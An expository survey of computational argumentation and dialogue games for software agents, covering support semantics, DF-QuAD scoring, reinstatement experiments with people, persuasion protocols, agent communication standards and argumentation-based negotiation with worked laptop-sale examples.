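What support does is harder to define than it looks. Suppose "the batteries are new" supports "the laptops will run all day", and somebody finds serial numbers showing that the batteries date from 2021. Under *necessary* support, a claim can't stand without its supporter, so the serial numbers also count against the laptops running all day. Under *deductive* support, anyone who accepts the supporter must accept the claim it supports, so attacks pass in the opposite direction. A trial showing that the laptops go flat by noon would therefore count against the batteries being new.

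A designer has to choose between these readings because they add different attacks to the graph. Prakken reports that Cohen and colleagues compared three readings of support with four ways in which one ASPIC+ argument can support another. They found only one full match, between necessary support and the support an argument gets from the smaller arguments inside it. Prakken concludes that the usual theory of bipolar frameworks still lacks a proper justification.

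Other methods replace acceptance and rejection with a number. One of them is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published in 2016. Each argument starts with a *base score* between 0 and 1, which represents its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. The method then combines the strengths of its attackers into one figure, and does the same for its supporters. For two attackers with strengths 0.6 and 0.5, the combined attack is

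1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

so each extra attacker adds something, but the total never exceeds 1. The argument's final strength depends on which side is stronger:

- If the attack is at least as strong as the support: strength = base − base × (attack − support)
- If the support is stronger: strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

An argument with a base score of 0.5, a combined attack of 0.8 and a combined support of 0.6 gets a final score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the attack and support values were swapped, the final score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. When attack and support are equal, the argument keeps its base score.

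The calculation is quick on a graph without loops. A program starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim in question. When two arguments attack each other, as *a* and *b* do, each strength depends on the other and the program has no place to start. Base scores can come from users' votes or a language model's estimates, but if they are arbitrary, the result is too. The formula also doesn't supply the threshold that the school's agent needs to decide whether a strength of 0.4 is enough to justify buying.

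### How people judge the same arguments

If agents argue with people, or help people argue with each other, it matters whether people accept the arguments that a semantics accepts. The best-known test concerns *reinstatement*, in which *c* defends *a* by attacking its attacker, *b*. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept *a* fully here.

For *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues asked 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai to judge six sets of arguments each. In one set, the original argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The attacking argument is that the battery is working because somebody changed it today, and the defending argument is that nobody changed it today because the garage was closed. On a scale from 1 (certainly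 false) to 7 (certainly true), participants gave the original conclusion an average of 5.9 when they saw the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence.

Participants' confidence moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not as far. Under Dung's semantics, they should have rejected the conclusion after the attack, but their average rating was at the midpoint of the scale, and it did not fully recover after the defence. The materials may partly explain this. In a separate check with 18 people, the defenders lowered confidence in the attackers' conclusions only from 5.1 to 4.1. If people still half believed the attacker, they had reason to keep some doubt about the original claim.

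Numerical methods give a similar pattern. In DF-QuAD, if every argument has a base score of 0.5, the strength of *a* is 0.5 alone, falls to 0.25 when *b* attacks it, and rises to 0.375 when *c* attacks *b*. This resemblance has encouraged researchers who prefer degrees of acceptance, but it doesn't show that people reason with such a formula.

In a second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared ordinary reinstatement with floating reinstatement. One set of arguments concerned Cody, who might be a bird and therefore able to fly. One defending argument was that Cody was a rabbit, and the other was that Cody was a cat. Confidence recovered after these contradictory defenders, and the researchers detected no difference from the recovery after a single defender. They take this as evidence for preferred semantics over grounded semantics, which accepts nothing here. The philosopher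 John Horty had earlier reported, without a formal survey, that most people he showed a floating conclusion were suspicious of it. Cody may be an easy case, because a listener can doubt both defenders and still think that Cody is probably not a bird.

Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people should avoid raising objections to its own case, even ones it can answer. This may help an agent persuade a buyer, but the buyer would often be better off hearing the objection.

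In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen again found that people rate a conclusion lower after its argument has been attacked and defended than when the argument appears alone. They recruited 130 people for each of three experiments. In the first, the 103 who finished gave the conclusion an average rating of 5.61 alone and 5.21 after the defence. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that people put their own doubts aside until the experimenter raises an objection. If so, showing all the arguments together should have raised the average above 5.21, but it was 5.12, which was not a significant difference. In the third experiment, participants read general versions of the arguments first, which raised their ratings at both stages but did not remove the gap.

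Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues offer another explanation, that participants may have had a different graph in mind. Because "the battery is working" and "the battery isn't working" contradict each other, someone could read them as two arguments that attack each other. The defence of Alex's claim is then no longer decisive, and *a* belongs to some preferred extensions but not all. On this reading, a lower rating would be consistent with Dung's theory. They cite an earlier experiment by Cramer and Guillaume in which some participants did read the arguments this way.

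Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people directly which attacks they saw between statements. They recruited 69 people online to judge one or both of two invented dialogues about flu vaccines, and collected 40 responses to each. At each of five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-level scale. They also marked whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

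In the dialogue about vaccinating hospital staff, no more than half of the 40 participants recognised all the intended attacks at any step, and 30% did at the last one. Seven recognised them at every step. Participants already disagreed about how the first two statements were related. The first was that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the second was that shots would be good for them because they meet the virus so often. Eighteen marked the second as a reason against the first, and 18 marked it as a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the task, but some participants had a sensible reason for accepting both statements. One explained that nobody should require the staff to have the shot, but that it would benefit those who chose to.

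Most participants used at least four levels of agreement, more than the three that Dung's semantics provide (accepted, rejected and undecided). They generally avoided believing two statements that they regarded as conflicting, so the idea of a conflict-free set matched their behaviour fairly well. They also saw many positive links between statements. The most common graph, for example, showed "the vaccine causes flu" as support for "a mask is enough protection", apparently because both helped the same speaker's case. Few participants changed their opinions much during the dialogues, and corrections often failed to change the minds of people persuaded by a false statement.

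Polberg and Hunter conclude that systems for dialogue need support relations and degrees of belief. Prakken replies that their experiment compared only abstract graphs with support and abstract graphs without it. A system such as ASPIC+ places support inside arguments, between premises and conclusions. The experiment could not test this approach because some of its "statements" were whole arguments and others were bare claims.

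He also questions whether such findings could refute a semantics. Dung's theory and ASPIC+ can serve as norms for how people or machines should argue, and people often fail to follow good norms. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare this to probability theory, which was not overturned when psychologists showed that people reason badly about probabilities. On this view, support for a semantics has to come from something other than how people actually argue. Dung, for example, showed that several established logics for reasoning with exceptions, and solutions from game theory, were special cases of his framework.

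The defence works well for two programs that settle a sale, since they can follow any norm their designers choose. It is weaker when people have to accept the result. Prakken himself wants a norm to use concepts that come naturally to people, so that they can apply it. Polberg and Hunter's results also reveal a problem that no choice of semantics can fix. If half the participants see an attack where the other half see support, the program may evaluate a graph that few of them would recognise. A tool for people should therefore let them check and correct the links before it calculates anything.

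## Writing the rules of a dialogue

In a dialogue, the participants add arguments to the graphs of the previous section one at a time, and a protocol sets who may add what and when. Researchers usually write such a protocol as a *dialogue game*, in which every utterance is a move and the rules determine which moves are legal at each point. The philosopher Charles Hamblin began the modern study of these games around 1970, and computer scientists later adapted them for software agents.

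### What the rules have to cover

McBurney and Parsons divide the specification of a dialogue game into seven parts. Here they are for a small persuasion game, in which a dealer's agent tries to convince a school's agent that some laptop batteries work:

- *Commencement rules* fix how the dialogue starts. The dealer's agent opens with a claim.
- *Locutions* are the types of move. This game has five: claim, why, argue, concede and retract.
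- *Rules for combining locutions* determine which moves can follow which. For example, an agent can retract a statement only after the other agent has challenged it.
- *Commitment rules* determine how each move changes the *commitment stores*, the public record of what each agent has asserted or conceded.
- *Rules for combining commitments* deal with conflicts. A new claim might replace an earlier one that contradicts it, or both might stay on record. In this game, a commitment stays until the agent retracts it.
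- *Rules for speaker order* assign the turn. The agent that is currently losing speaks.
- *Termination rules* end the dialogue, here when the agent whose turn it is has no legal move.

McBurney and Parsons's earlier *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems* listed only five parts, leaving out speaker order and conflicts between commitments. Such conflicts matter when one dialogue takes place inside another. In the car sale described above, Paul withdrew his objection to French cars during a persuasion dialogue, and a designer has to decide whether that withdrawal binds him when the haggling resumes.

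In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken adds an outcome rule. The outcome of a negotiation is a division of resources, and the outcome of a persuasion dialogue is a winner and a loser. He also warns against confusing commitments with beliefs. A suspect who knows he is guilty can still plead innocent, and the plea is recorded as his commitment.

### Attacks and surrenders

In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) requires every move after the first to target an earlier move by the other side. Each reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it.

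| Locution | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | argue for *p* | retract *p* | None |
| argue for *p* | why *r*, for any reason *r* in the argument; argue against it | concede *r*; concede *p*, if the argument was a counterargument | Adds *p* and the reasons |
| concede *p* | None | None | Adds *p* |
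| retract *p* | None | None | Removes *p* |

A program can use these replies to work out who is ahead after any move. A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is *out*. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. The proponent, who made the opening claim, is ahead while that claim is in; otherwise the opponent is ahead. An agent that concedes one reason in an argument has not surrendered to the whole argument, since it can still attack another part of it.

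The strictest of Prakken's three protocols adds a relevance rule. An attack is legal only if it changes the status of the opening claim, and a surrender is legal only where an attack would have changed that status. The losing agent keeps the turn until it is winning, so a turn has any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack.

### A dispute about batteries

The following dialogue uses all five locutions under the relevance rule. The stores are shown as they stand after each move.

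| Move | Utterance | Replies to | Dealer's store | School's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dealer claims: the batteries work | – | works | empty | Dealer |
| 2 | School asks why they work | 1 | works | empty | School |
| 3 | Dealer argues: they work, because they passed our test | 2 | works; passed | empty | Dealer |
| 4 | School concedes: they passed | 3 | works; passed | passed | Dealer |
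| 5 | School argues: the pass proves nothing, because the tester left the laptops plugged in | 3 | works; passed | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing | School |
| 6 | Dealer argues: they work, because they are new | 2 | works; passed; new | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing | Dealer |
| 7 | School asks why it should believe they are new | 6 | works; passed; new | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing | School |
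| 8 | Dealer retracts: they are new | 7 | works; passed | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing | School |
| 9 | Dealer argues: they work, because they ran for six hours unplugged | 2 | works; passed; ran six hours | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing | Dealer |
| 10 | School concedes: the batteries work | 1 | works; passed; ran six hours | passed; plugged in; pass proves nothing; works | Dealer |

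The dealer's agent never answers the point about the plug. It goes back to move 2 and gives a different reason, withdraws that reason when the school's agent questions it, and then gives a third. Of the three attacks on move 2, those at moves 3 and 6 are out and the one at move 9 is in, so move 2 is out and the opening claim is in. At move 10 the school's agent surrenders to that claim. No later attack can change the claim's status, so neither agent has a legal move and the dialogue ends.

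The final stores share two statements, that the batteries work and that they passed the test. The school's agent never conceded that the batteries ran for six hours, so the dealer's agent could not treat that as common ground in a later dispute.

### How much freedom to allow

A stricter protocol would allow only one reply to each move. The dealer's agent would then have used up its reply to move 2 on the argument about the test, and after move 5 it would have had to defend that argument or lose. Prakken recommends strict rules when time is short, but shows that they can be unfair. Statements made late in a dialogue sometimes make possible a new argument against an early move, but an agent that has already replied to that move cannot use it.

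The freedom to go back can also prolong a dialogue. The dealer's agent tried three reasons, and the rules would have let it try many more. Walton and Krabbe observed that the more freely a protocol allows retractions, the more easily a participant in trouble can retreat and try something else, which keeps the conflict from being resolved. Prakken's game limits this a little by allowing an agent to retract a statement only when the other side has challenged it.

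Another choice is whether an agent can make several attacks in one turn. If the school's agent had a second objection at move 5, the relevance rule would have stopped it from raising that objection then, because the first had already put the agent ahead. Prakken's weaker relevance rule allows an extra attack if it gives the speaker another way to win or removes one of the other side's. The other side must then answer every attack to get ahead again. The weaker rule suits parliamentary debates and other settings where people can't reply immediately, but some of the answers will turn out to be unnecessary.

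Both versions of the rule test only where a move fits in the dialogue, so "You owe me 50,000 dollars, because the earth is round" could pass. The requirement to name a target also excludes some good questions. Prakken describes a witness who says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away in the summer. The early questions attack nothing she has said, so the game doesn't allow them. Walton and Krabbe's system allows them through a separate question locution, but participants can also use it to change the subject.

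The rules must also determine who loses if nobody produces evidence. In Prakken's game, a claim challenged with a bare "why" fails unless its maker defends it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim. Fan and Toni's dialogues have no such challenge, and an assumption stands until somebody builds an argument for its contrary, which puts the burden on the doubter. If the dealer's agent could assume that the batteries work, the school's agent would need evidence about laptops it hasn't received. It seems sensible to place the burden on the side that can get the evidence more easily, in this case the dealer. In Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, a model of civil pleading in Anglo-American law, a party can challenge the other side's challenge, which leaves the question for the trial.

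### Keeping strategy out of the protocol

The protocol allowed the school's agent to ask for evidence of the six-hour run at move 10, but the agent's strategy led it to concede instead. Prakken suggests, as one strategic principle, that an agent should not surrender while it is ahead. An agent that ignored this principle would play badly without breaking the protocol's rules.

Some designers put part of the strategy into the rules. In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge give each agent one attitude to making claims and another to accepting them. A *confident* agent can assert anything it has an argument for, a *careful* one only if it has no stronger argument for the opposite, and a *thoughtful* one only if its argument is acceptable given everything it knows. *Credulous*, *cautious* and *skeptical* agents respectively apply the same three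 tests to what others say. In their persuasion protocol, an agent must accept a claim whenever its attitude allows.

Prakken tries out a protocol of this kind on another dispute between Paul and Olga. Paul believes his car is safe because it has an airbag, and Olga believes it isn't because newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. He keeps their beliefs the same and varies the other settings:

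- When each reasons only from their own beliefs, Paul claims that the car is safe and Olga claims that it isn't. The protocol requires Paul to repeat himself but also forbids repetition, so the dialogue ends there.
- When they also reason from each other's commitments, Olga concedes at once. Paul's bare claim counts as an argument for itself, and hers is no stronger.
- When Olga becomes thoughtful and skeptical, only Paul gets to present his reasons, and they don't agree.
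- When she is careful and skeptical, only Olga gets to present hers, and they don't agree.

The strict procedure keeps dialogues short and makes them easier to analyse, but whether a move is legal depends on an agent's private beliefs, which the other participant can't inspect. That may be acceptable when one company builds all the agents, but in an open market, rules that refer only to the public record are easier to enforce.

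### What a designer should prove

A designer should try to prove that dialogues terminate. The information-seeking protocol of Parsons and colleagues shows how the rules can ensure this. One agent asks a question, the other answers, and the first either accepts the answer or challenges it. After a challenge, the second agent states its reasons, and the first goes through them one by one. If the first challenges a basic premise, the second can only repeat it, so the first soon has nothing left to ask. An earlier, more flexible version let agents introduce new questions at several points, so two agents could talk forever.

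Prakken doubts that proofs of termination have much practical value. Real participants can consult a database or ask a third party in the middle of a dialogue, so they rarely run out of things to say. They usually stop because they agree to or because someone makes them, so his outcome rule determines a current winner after every move.

*Soundness* means that if the proponent wins, the opening claim is acceptable given what the participants said. *Completeness* means that if the claim is acceptable on that basis, the proponent wins. Prakken calls completeness fairness and proves both properties for finite dialogues in which nobody surrenders. In these dialogues, the proponent is ahead exactly when the arguments that the participants still defend include one for the claim that is justified under grounded semantics. He excludes surrenders because an agent can always concede a position it was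 winning.

The proof also assumes that the participants have made every counterargument that follows from what they have said. Suppose the dealer's agent says that its staff fitted new batteries in June. Later, to rebut a charge that somebody damaged the connectors, it says that nobody has opened the cases since May. Together these statements give the school's agent an argument that the batteries aren't new. If the school's agent overlooks it, the dealer's agent can win with a claim that its own statements undermine.

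Both properties concern only what the participants say, and the participants may know more than they say. Prakken gives an example for the strict protocol with attitudes in which one agent's only argument for a claim rests on a premise that the other agent has good reason to reject. In the laptop sale, the dealer's agent might have no reason to think the batteries work except its belief that they are new, while the school's agent has evidence that they are old. If the dealer's agent says only "the batteries work", the school's agent has no argument for the opposite and must concede, so the evidence that would have defeated the claim never comes up.

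### Building one framework from both agents' utterances

Fan and Toni obtain soundness by having the agents build an assumption-based framework together as they talk. The dialogue opens with a claim. After that, an agent can contribute a rule, an assumption or a contrary, or pass. Neither agent needs to have a whole argument, because one can supply a rule and the other the assumption that completes it.

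Their example is a dialogue between two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Juror 8 claims that the boy is innocent. Juror 9 adds the rule that he is innocent if nobody has proved him guilty, and Juror 8 states the assumption that nobody has. They then work together on the case against him, which depends on two witnesses. The second witness contradicts the first but has poor eyesight. After fourteen contributions, both jurors pass. The resulting framework contains seven rules, three assumptions and a contrary for each assumption. The boy's innocence is in its grounded extension, because the objections to both witnesses rest on facts that nothing in the framework attacks.

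A program could evaluate the framework at the end with any standard solver. Fan and Toni instead write rules and tests that guarantee the result as the dialogue proceeds. The program maintains a *debate tree* in which every statement belongs to a proponent or an opponent. These are roles, and one agent can contribute to both. The rules require each contribution to extend an argument or begin an attack on one, and they restrict the proponent to a single line of defence. When the agents stop, the program applies three tests:

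1. Nobody can legally reuse a rule, assumption or contrary that is already in the dialogue. This closes the gap in the example about June and May, because every argument that the utterances make possible must appear in the tree.
2. The proponent has the last word. An attack on one of its assumptions answers every completed opposing argument, and its own arguments have no missing parts.
3. The proponent does not rely on any assumption that it attacks elsewhere.

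If the dialogue passes all three, the tree corresponds to a finite dispute tree, and the claim is in the grounded extension. Fan and Toni also consider a filter that stops the same argument from attacking the same assumption twice. The filter can cut off an exchange that would otherwise repeat forever, so the finite tree may represent an infinite dispute. In that case, they can guarantee only that the claim is admissible. If the agents try several lines of defence, the program separates them into a *debate forest*, with a tree for each. Under similar conditions, one successful tree is enough.

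These theorems guarantee that the claim of a successful dialogue is acceptable, but not that two agents will establish every claim their combined knowledge supports. The proof still holds for the framework the agents built even if one of them withheld a rule or invented one.

### How dialogues fail

Endless repetition is easiest to see when two arguments attack each other, like the dealer's test and the bad reviews in the previous section. Prakken forbids an agent to give the same reply to the same move twice, as do Fan and Toni, but here each repetition answers a new move, so the rule allows it. In the transcript, the same statements recur with ever higher target numbers, and the commitment stores stop changing. Fan and Toni's filter prevents this.

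An agent can also stall by asking "why" about every reason in every new argument, which Prakken calls filibustering. Asking "why" adds nothing to the staller's store, while the other agent's store grows with each answer. A time limit alone favors the staller, since under Prakken's outcome rule an agent that has just asked an unanswered question is usually ahead. One remedy is to require agents to justify their doubts. McBurney and Parsons's Fatio protocol distinguishes a question from a challenge. Both ask for reasons, but an agent that makes a challenge must also be ready to justify its own refusal to assert the claim. A designer could allow a few questions and then require challenges.

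A deadlock occurs when the rules leave a participant without a legal move, or without the one it needs, while the dispute is still open. Paul and Olga's two-move dialogue is a deadlock, and its transcript ends with two opposing claims and no concession. Sensible rules can combine to produce one. Prakken considers adding a rule that an agent's commitments must be consistent, and constructs an abstract example of what can go wrong. In the laptop sale, it might go like this:

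1. The dealer's agent argues that the batteries work because the dealer replaced them. When the school's agent asks for proof, it argues instead that they ran for six hours, and leaves its first statement on record.
2. The school's agent objects that the dealer did not replace the batteries, so they have probably swollen and damaged the cases.
3. A good answer would be that old batteries that ran for six hours can't have swollen. To give it, the dealer's agent has to say that the batteries are old, which contradicts its earlier statement.
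4. It can't retract that statement, because a retraction there no longer affects who is ahead and the relevance rule forbids it.

Developers can look for such traps before they release a protocol. McBurney and Parsons describe a way to define each locution as an instruction that changes the state of an imaginary shared machine. A developer can then search for states with no legal move.

Finally, two participants can read the same locution differently. McBurney and Parsons compare "I command you to wash the car" with "I promise you to wash the car", which have the same form but give the job to different people. Only the speaker can revoke the command, and only the listener can release the speaker from the promise. In a transcript, this failure shows up as different commitment stores for the same utterances, or as silence because each side thinks the other owes a reply. If the school's agent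 uses "challenge" to mean a simple question, the dealer's agent may wait for reasons that never come.

### Why communication standards did not settle the matter

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, tried to give all agents a common language. Each message in this language has an outer layer that names one of 22 locutions and an inner layer that gives the content in any logical language the agents share. In an example from McBurney and Parsons, one agent uses the locution *inform* to tell another that it is raining today.

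FIPA's language has no locutions for challenging a claim, justifying it or retracting it. It also doesn't restrict which message can follow which or when an agent can speak. Fatio adds five locutions (assert, question, challenge, justify and retract) and six rules for combining them. McBurney, Parsons and Wooldridge assessed FIPA's language and several dialogue games against thirteen desirable properties and found that all of them fell short to some degree.

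FIPA also defined its locutions by what agents believe and intend. An agent can use *inform* only if it believes the statement, intends the other agent to believe it, and thinks the other agent has no view on it yet. The last condition would stop an agent from proving its identity with a password that the receiver already knows. A more basic problem is that nobody can check these conditions from outside. McBurney and Parsons point out that a developer would have to inspect the other agent's internal state or code, and that a sufficiently clever agent could simulate whatever state the rules require. A commitment store avoids this problem because it records only what an agent has said in public, though it doesn't show whether the agent meant it.

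More recent protocols mostly serve a different purpose. Google released A2A (short for Agent2Agent) in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and other agents send it messages containing text, files or structured data. The receiving agent can turn a request into a task, then reject the task or report that it is in progress, needs more input, is complete or has failed. A2A does not mark messages as claims, challenges or concessions, or record what either side is committed to. Two agents built on language models can argue in prose over A2A, but their message log will not give them an agreed account of who conceded what. Developers could send locutions and targets as structured data, and A2A lets an agent declare such an extension on its card, but the developers would still have to write the rules of the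 dialogue themselves.

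## Negotiating with reasons as well as offers

In *argumentation-based negotiation*, the parties exchange criticisms, explanations, threats and promises as well as offers. A protocol determines which moves an agent may make, but the agent also needs methods for deciding whether to believe a reason it hears and which of its own reasons to give.

### Evaluating, generating and selecting arguments

An agent that exchanges only offers checks whether it can do its part of each one and whether it would gain more than it gives up. Exchanging arguments adds three tasks. The agent has to *evaluate* each argument it receives, deciding whether to accept it and, if so, what to change in response. It also has to *generate* arguments of its own and *select* one to send.

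In the laptop sale, the school's agent is told that 45 euros of the price pays for a new battery. Even if it believes this, it has to work out whether the school needs the battery. It could then reply that the laptops will stay plugged in, that another dealer charges less for batteries, or that the school will buy elsewhere. The first reply gives the dealer information about the school, the second may lead the dealer to ask for proof, and the third may end the talks.

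Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, built an early negotiation framework based largely on a logic of argument. In their best-known example, one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. A second agent has a nail and wants to use it to hang a mirror. The first asks for the nail, and the second criticises the request by explaining that it needs the nail for the mirror. A bare refusal would not have given the first agent this reason, which it can attack because a screw will also hold a mirror. It offers the screw and screwdriver in exchange for the nail and sends its argument with the offer. The second agent can check each step of the argument against what it knows before it accepts.

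A lecture on this framework by Prakken (1998), *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, describes how an agent generates a proposal by arguing with itself, and the agents evaluate the proposal by arguing with each other. This saves effort because an agent can support its proposal with the same reasons that led to it.

### Threats, rewards and appeals

The argument about the screw concerned whether a plan would work. An agent can also try to change the consequences of refusing. It can make a threat ("If you don't cut the price, we'll warn other schools about you") or promise a reward ("If you cut the price, we'll order from you again next year"). It can also appeal to something that already holds, such as a past promise, the usual practice in the trade or the listener's own interests.

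Kraus, Sycara and Evanchik (1998) gave such arguments a logical form in *Reaching Agreements through Argumentation*. Each of their agents keeps a model of what the other side believes, wants and intends, and searches it for a means of persuasion. To make a threat, an agent must find a goal that it can damage and that the listener values more than the concession. The agent tries mild appeals first and threats last. Kraus and colleagues built this into a program, the Automated Negotiation Agent, and demonstrated it in Blocks World, a simple simulation in which agents rearrange blocks.

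A listener has to judge whether the speaker would carry out a threat. Suppose the school wants 20 euros off each of forty laptops, which would cost the dealer 800 euros, and threatens to warn other schools about the dealer if it refuses. The warning would cost the dealer 3,000 euros in lost sales. If the dealer's agent puts the chance of a warning at one in five, the expected loss is 600 euros and the agent should refuse. At one in three, the expected loss is 1,000 euros and it should give in. An agent's threats will therefore stop working if it never carries them out.

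Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003), in *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, modelled how an agent chooses which argument to send. Their agent uses a strong argument, such as a threat, when it badly needs the deal and has little trust in the other side, and an appeal when it trusts the other side and has less at stake. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla (2020), in *Measuring the strength of threats, rewards, and appeals in persuasive negotiation dialogues*, calculate the strength of such arguments, taking into account the speaker's credibility and how committed the listener is to the goal at stake, since a threat to a goal the listener has only vaguely considered has little force.

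Threats fit poorly in a field that aims at mutually acceptable agreements, because a dealer that gives in to a threat may end up worse off than if it had never met the school. A designer can leave threats out of the protocol, but a skilled negotiator can often phrase a threat as information.

### A mediator that changes the dispute

A third party can also supply the arguments. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER mediates between a company and a union. As Sycara (1990) explains in *Dispute Mediation*, the program retrieves a similar dispute from its records and suggests a settlement based on it. If one side rejects the settlement, the program either improves it or generates an argument to change how that side sees it.

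PERSUADER represents each side's preferences by *multi-attribute utility*, which scores a contract on each issue and adds up the scores according to how much each issue matters. Suppose the union gives wages 70% of the weight and job security 30%. A proposed contract scores 40 out of 100 on wages and 90 on security, so its total is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55

and the union, which wants at least 60, rejects it. The mediator could look for a contract with higher wages. It could also argue that a larger rise would lead the company to move work elsewhere. If this persuades the union to weigh the two issues equally, the same contract scores 65 and the union accepts it.

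The argument can be any claim that links the contract to something the union wants. The program finds these links by searching a network of each side's goals, in which, for example, higher wages raise costs and higher costs threaten jobs. It can show that acceptance would serve one of the union's goals or that refusal would endanger one. Sycara's *Negotiation Planning* (1990) adds that the program can restructure the problem during the talks, so the parties may finish by negotiating different issues from the ones they started with.

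Sycara concluded that persuasive argument is central to negotiation. The program's tests used simulated labour disputes, so they show that it could produce settlements and arguments, but not that a real union would have accepted them. A mediator of this kind also has considerable power. In the example, the contract did not improve, and whether the union gained from accepting it depends on whether the company really would have moved the work. The same concern applies to online dispute resolution services that suggest settlements to the parties.

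### Asking why the other side wants something

In *interest-based negotiation*, agents explain the goals behind their demands and suggest other ways to meet them. The idea comes from human negotiation, where Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized it in *Getting to Yes*. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) tested it in one of the few large simulations in this area.

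In one example, a customer wants to rent a car for four days and offers 200 dollars. The travel agent asks for 400, and neither will move far enough to reach a deal. The agent then asks what the car is for and learns that the customer has to get to a conference in Sydney. The customer had thought that flying cost more than renting a car, but a ticket is only 250 dollars, so the customer buys one. If the agent earns 100 dollars on either sale, it has reached a deal without making a concession.

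In the simulation, each agent has one main goal and several plans for reaching it. A plan requires a set of items, some of which the other agent may own. Each agent knows what its own items are worth to it, but can only estimate the value of the other's. It picks the plan that looks cheapest and bargains for the items it lacks, offering its own items or money in return.

The bargaining is a version of the monotonic concession protocol described above. An agent's next offer is worth, to that agent,

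(value of its own last offer + value of the other side's last offer) ÷ 2

so each concession halves the gap as that agent sees it. If the halfway point would be a loss, or cost more money than the agent has, it repeats its last offer.

Agents that can also ask for reasons use three further messages. An agent sends *why* to ask for the goal behind a request, and the other agent states the goal with *because*. An agent sends *cheaper* to suggest a different plan for the same goal that it thinks would cost less. If it has nothing cheaper to suggest, it can send *why* again about the goal it has just learned, until it reaches the other agent's main goal. An agent that receives a suggestion changes its estimates until the suggested plan looks slightly cheaper than its current one.

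The agents bargain first and ask for reasons only after the bargaining fails. Pasquier and colleagues chose this order because an agent can lose out by revealing its goal too soon. For example, if the travel agent made more money on flights, it could pretend to have no cars once it learned that the customer's goal was to get to Sydney.

### One negotiation, with and without reasons

In the paper's detailed example, agent A has three plans. The two agents put different prices on them:

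| A's plan | Items A needs from B | A's estimate of the cost | B's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Three | 1,209 | 999 |
| Plan 2 | Two | 1,156 | 1,195 |
| Plan 3 | None | 1,200 | 1,036 |

A chooses plan 2 and asks for two of B's items. B's favourite plan requires four of A's items, so they try to arrange a swap. B wants A to add 208 in money, and A wants B to add 195. B values its own proposal at +168 and A's at −235, so a deal halfway between them would leave B with a loss of 33.5. A would lose 6.5 on the same deal. Both repeat their proposals, and the talks fail.

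If the agents don't exchange reasons, each now drops its plan and tries the next one on its list. A turns to plan 3, which needs nothing from B, and reaches its goal at a cost of 1,200. B's other plan needs three of A's items. B would pay at most 1,035 for them and A would accept no less than 1,039, so the bargaining fails again and B never reaches its goal.

When the agents can exchange reasons, each responds to the first failure by asking why the other wanted those items. B can't improve on the first goal A reveals, so it asks again and learns A's main goal. B estimates that plans 1 and 3 are both cheaper than plan 2, but it mentions only plan 1 because plan 3 would earn B nothing. A believes B and revises its estimates, so plan 1 now costs 1,191 and plan 2 costs 1,192. A therefore asks for three of B's items, B asks for three of A's, and they agree on a swap with some money added. Both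 agents reach their goals, and A's plan costs 9 less than it would have without reasons.

### What the simulations found

Pasquier and colleagues then varied how wrong the agents' estimates were. Each agent misjudged the value of the other's items by −70% to +70%, in steps of 5%, which makes 841 combinations. For each combination, they generated 100 sets of goals and items and ran every set twice, once with offers only and once with reasons as well. This gave 168,200 negotiations for each of three scenarios. In the first, A buys and B sells. In the second, both agents have goals but only B can ask for reasons and suggest plans. In the third, both can.

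The table gives the average difference that reasons made. "Extra goals" is the number of cases per hundred in which the agent reached its goal only with reasons, minus the number in which it did so only without them.

| Scenario | Errors | Whose result | Extra goals | Saving on the plan | Extra gain from deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Both undervalue | Buyer | 13.4 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
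| Only B advises | B undervalues | A | 8.4 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| Only B advises | B undervalues | B | 1.8 | 8.9 | 22.3 |
| Only B advises | A undervalues, B overvalues | B | −1.8 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| Both advise | All combinations | Both, added together | 8.1 | 67.6 | 16.1 |
| Both advise | Both overvalue | Both, added together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The savings are modest. A plan in these simulations used four items, each worth between 50 and 500 to its owner, so a saving of 56.4 is about 5% of a typical plan's cost.

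Exchanging reasons helped when agents undervalued each other's items. Such agents offer too little, so their bargaining fails and they ask why. Agents that overvalue each other's items offer too much, so the first round of bargaining succeeds and nobody asks for a reason. The method therefore leaves overvaluation uncorrected. For example, a buyer who greatly overestimates what a car is worth quickly agrees to a bad price, without the exchange of reasons that would have helped.

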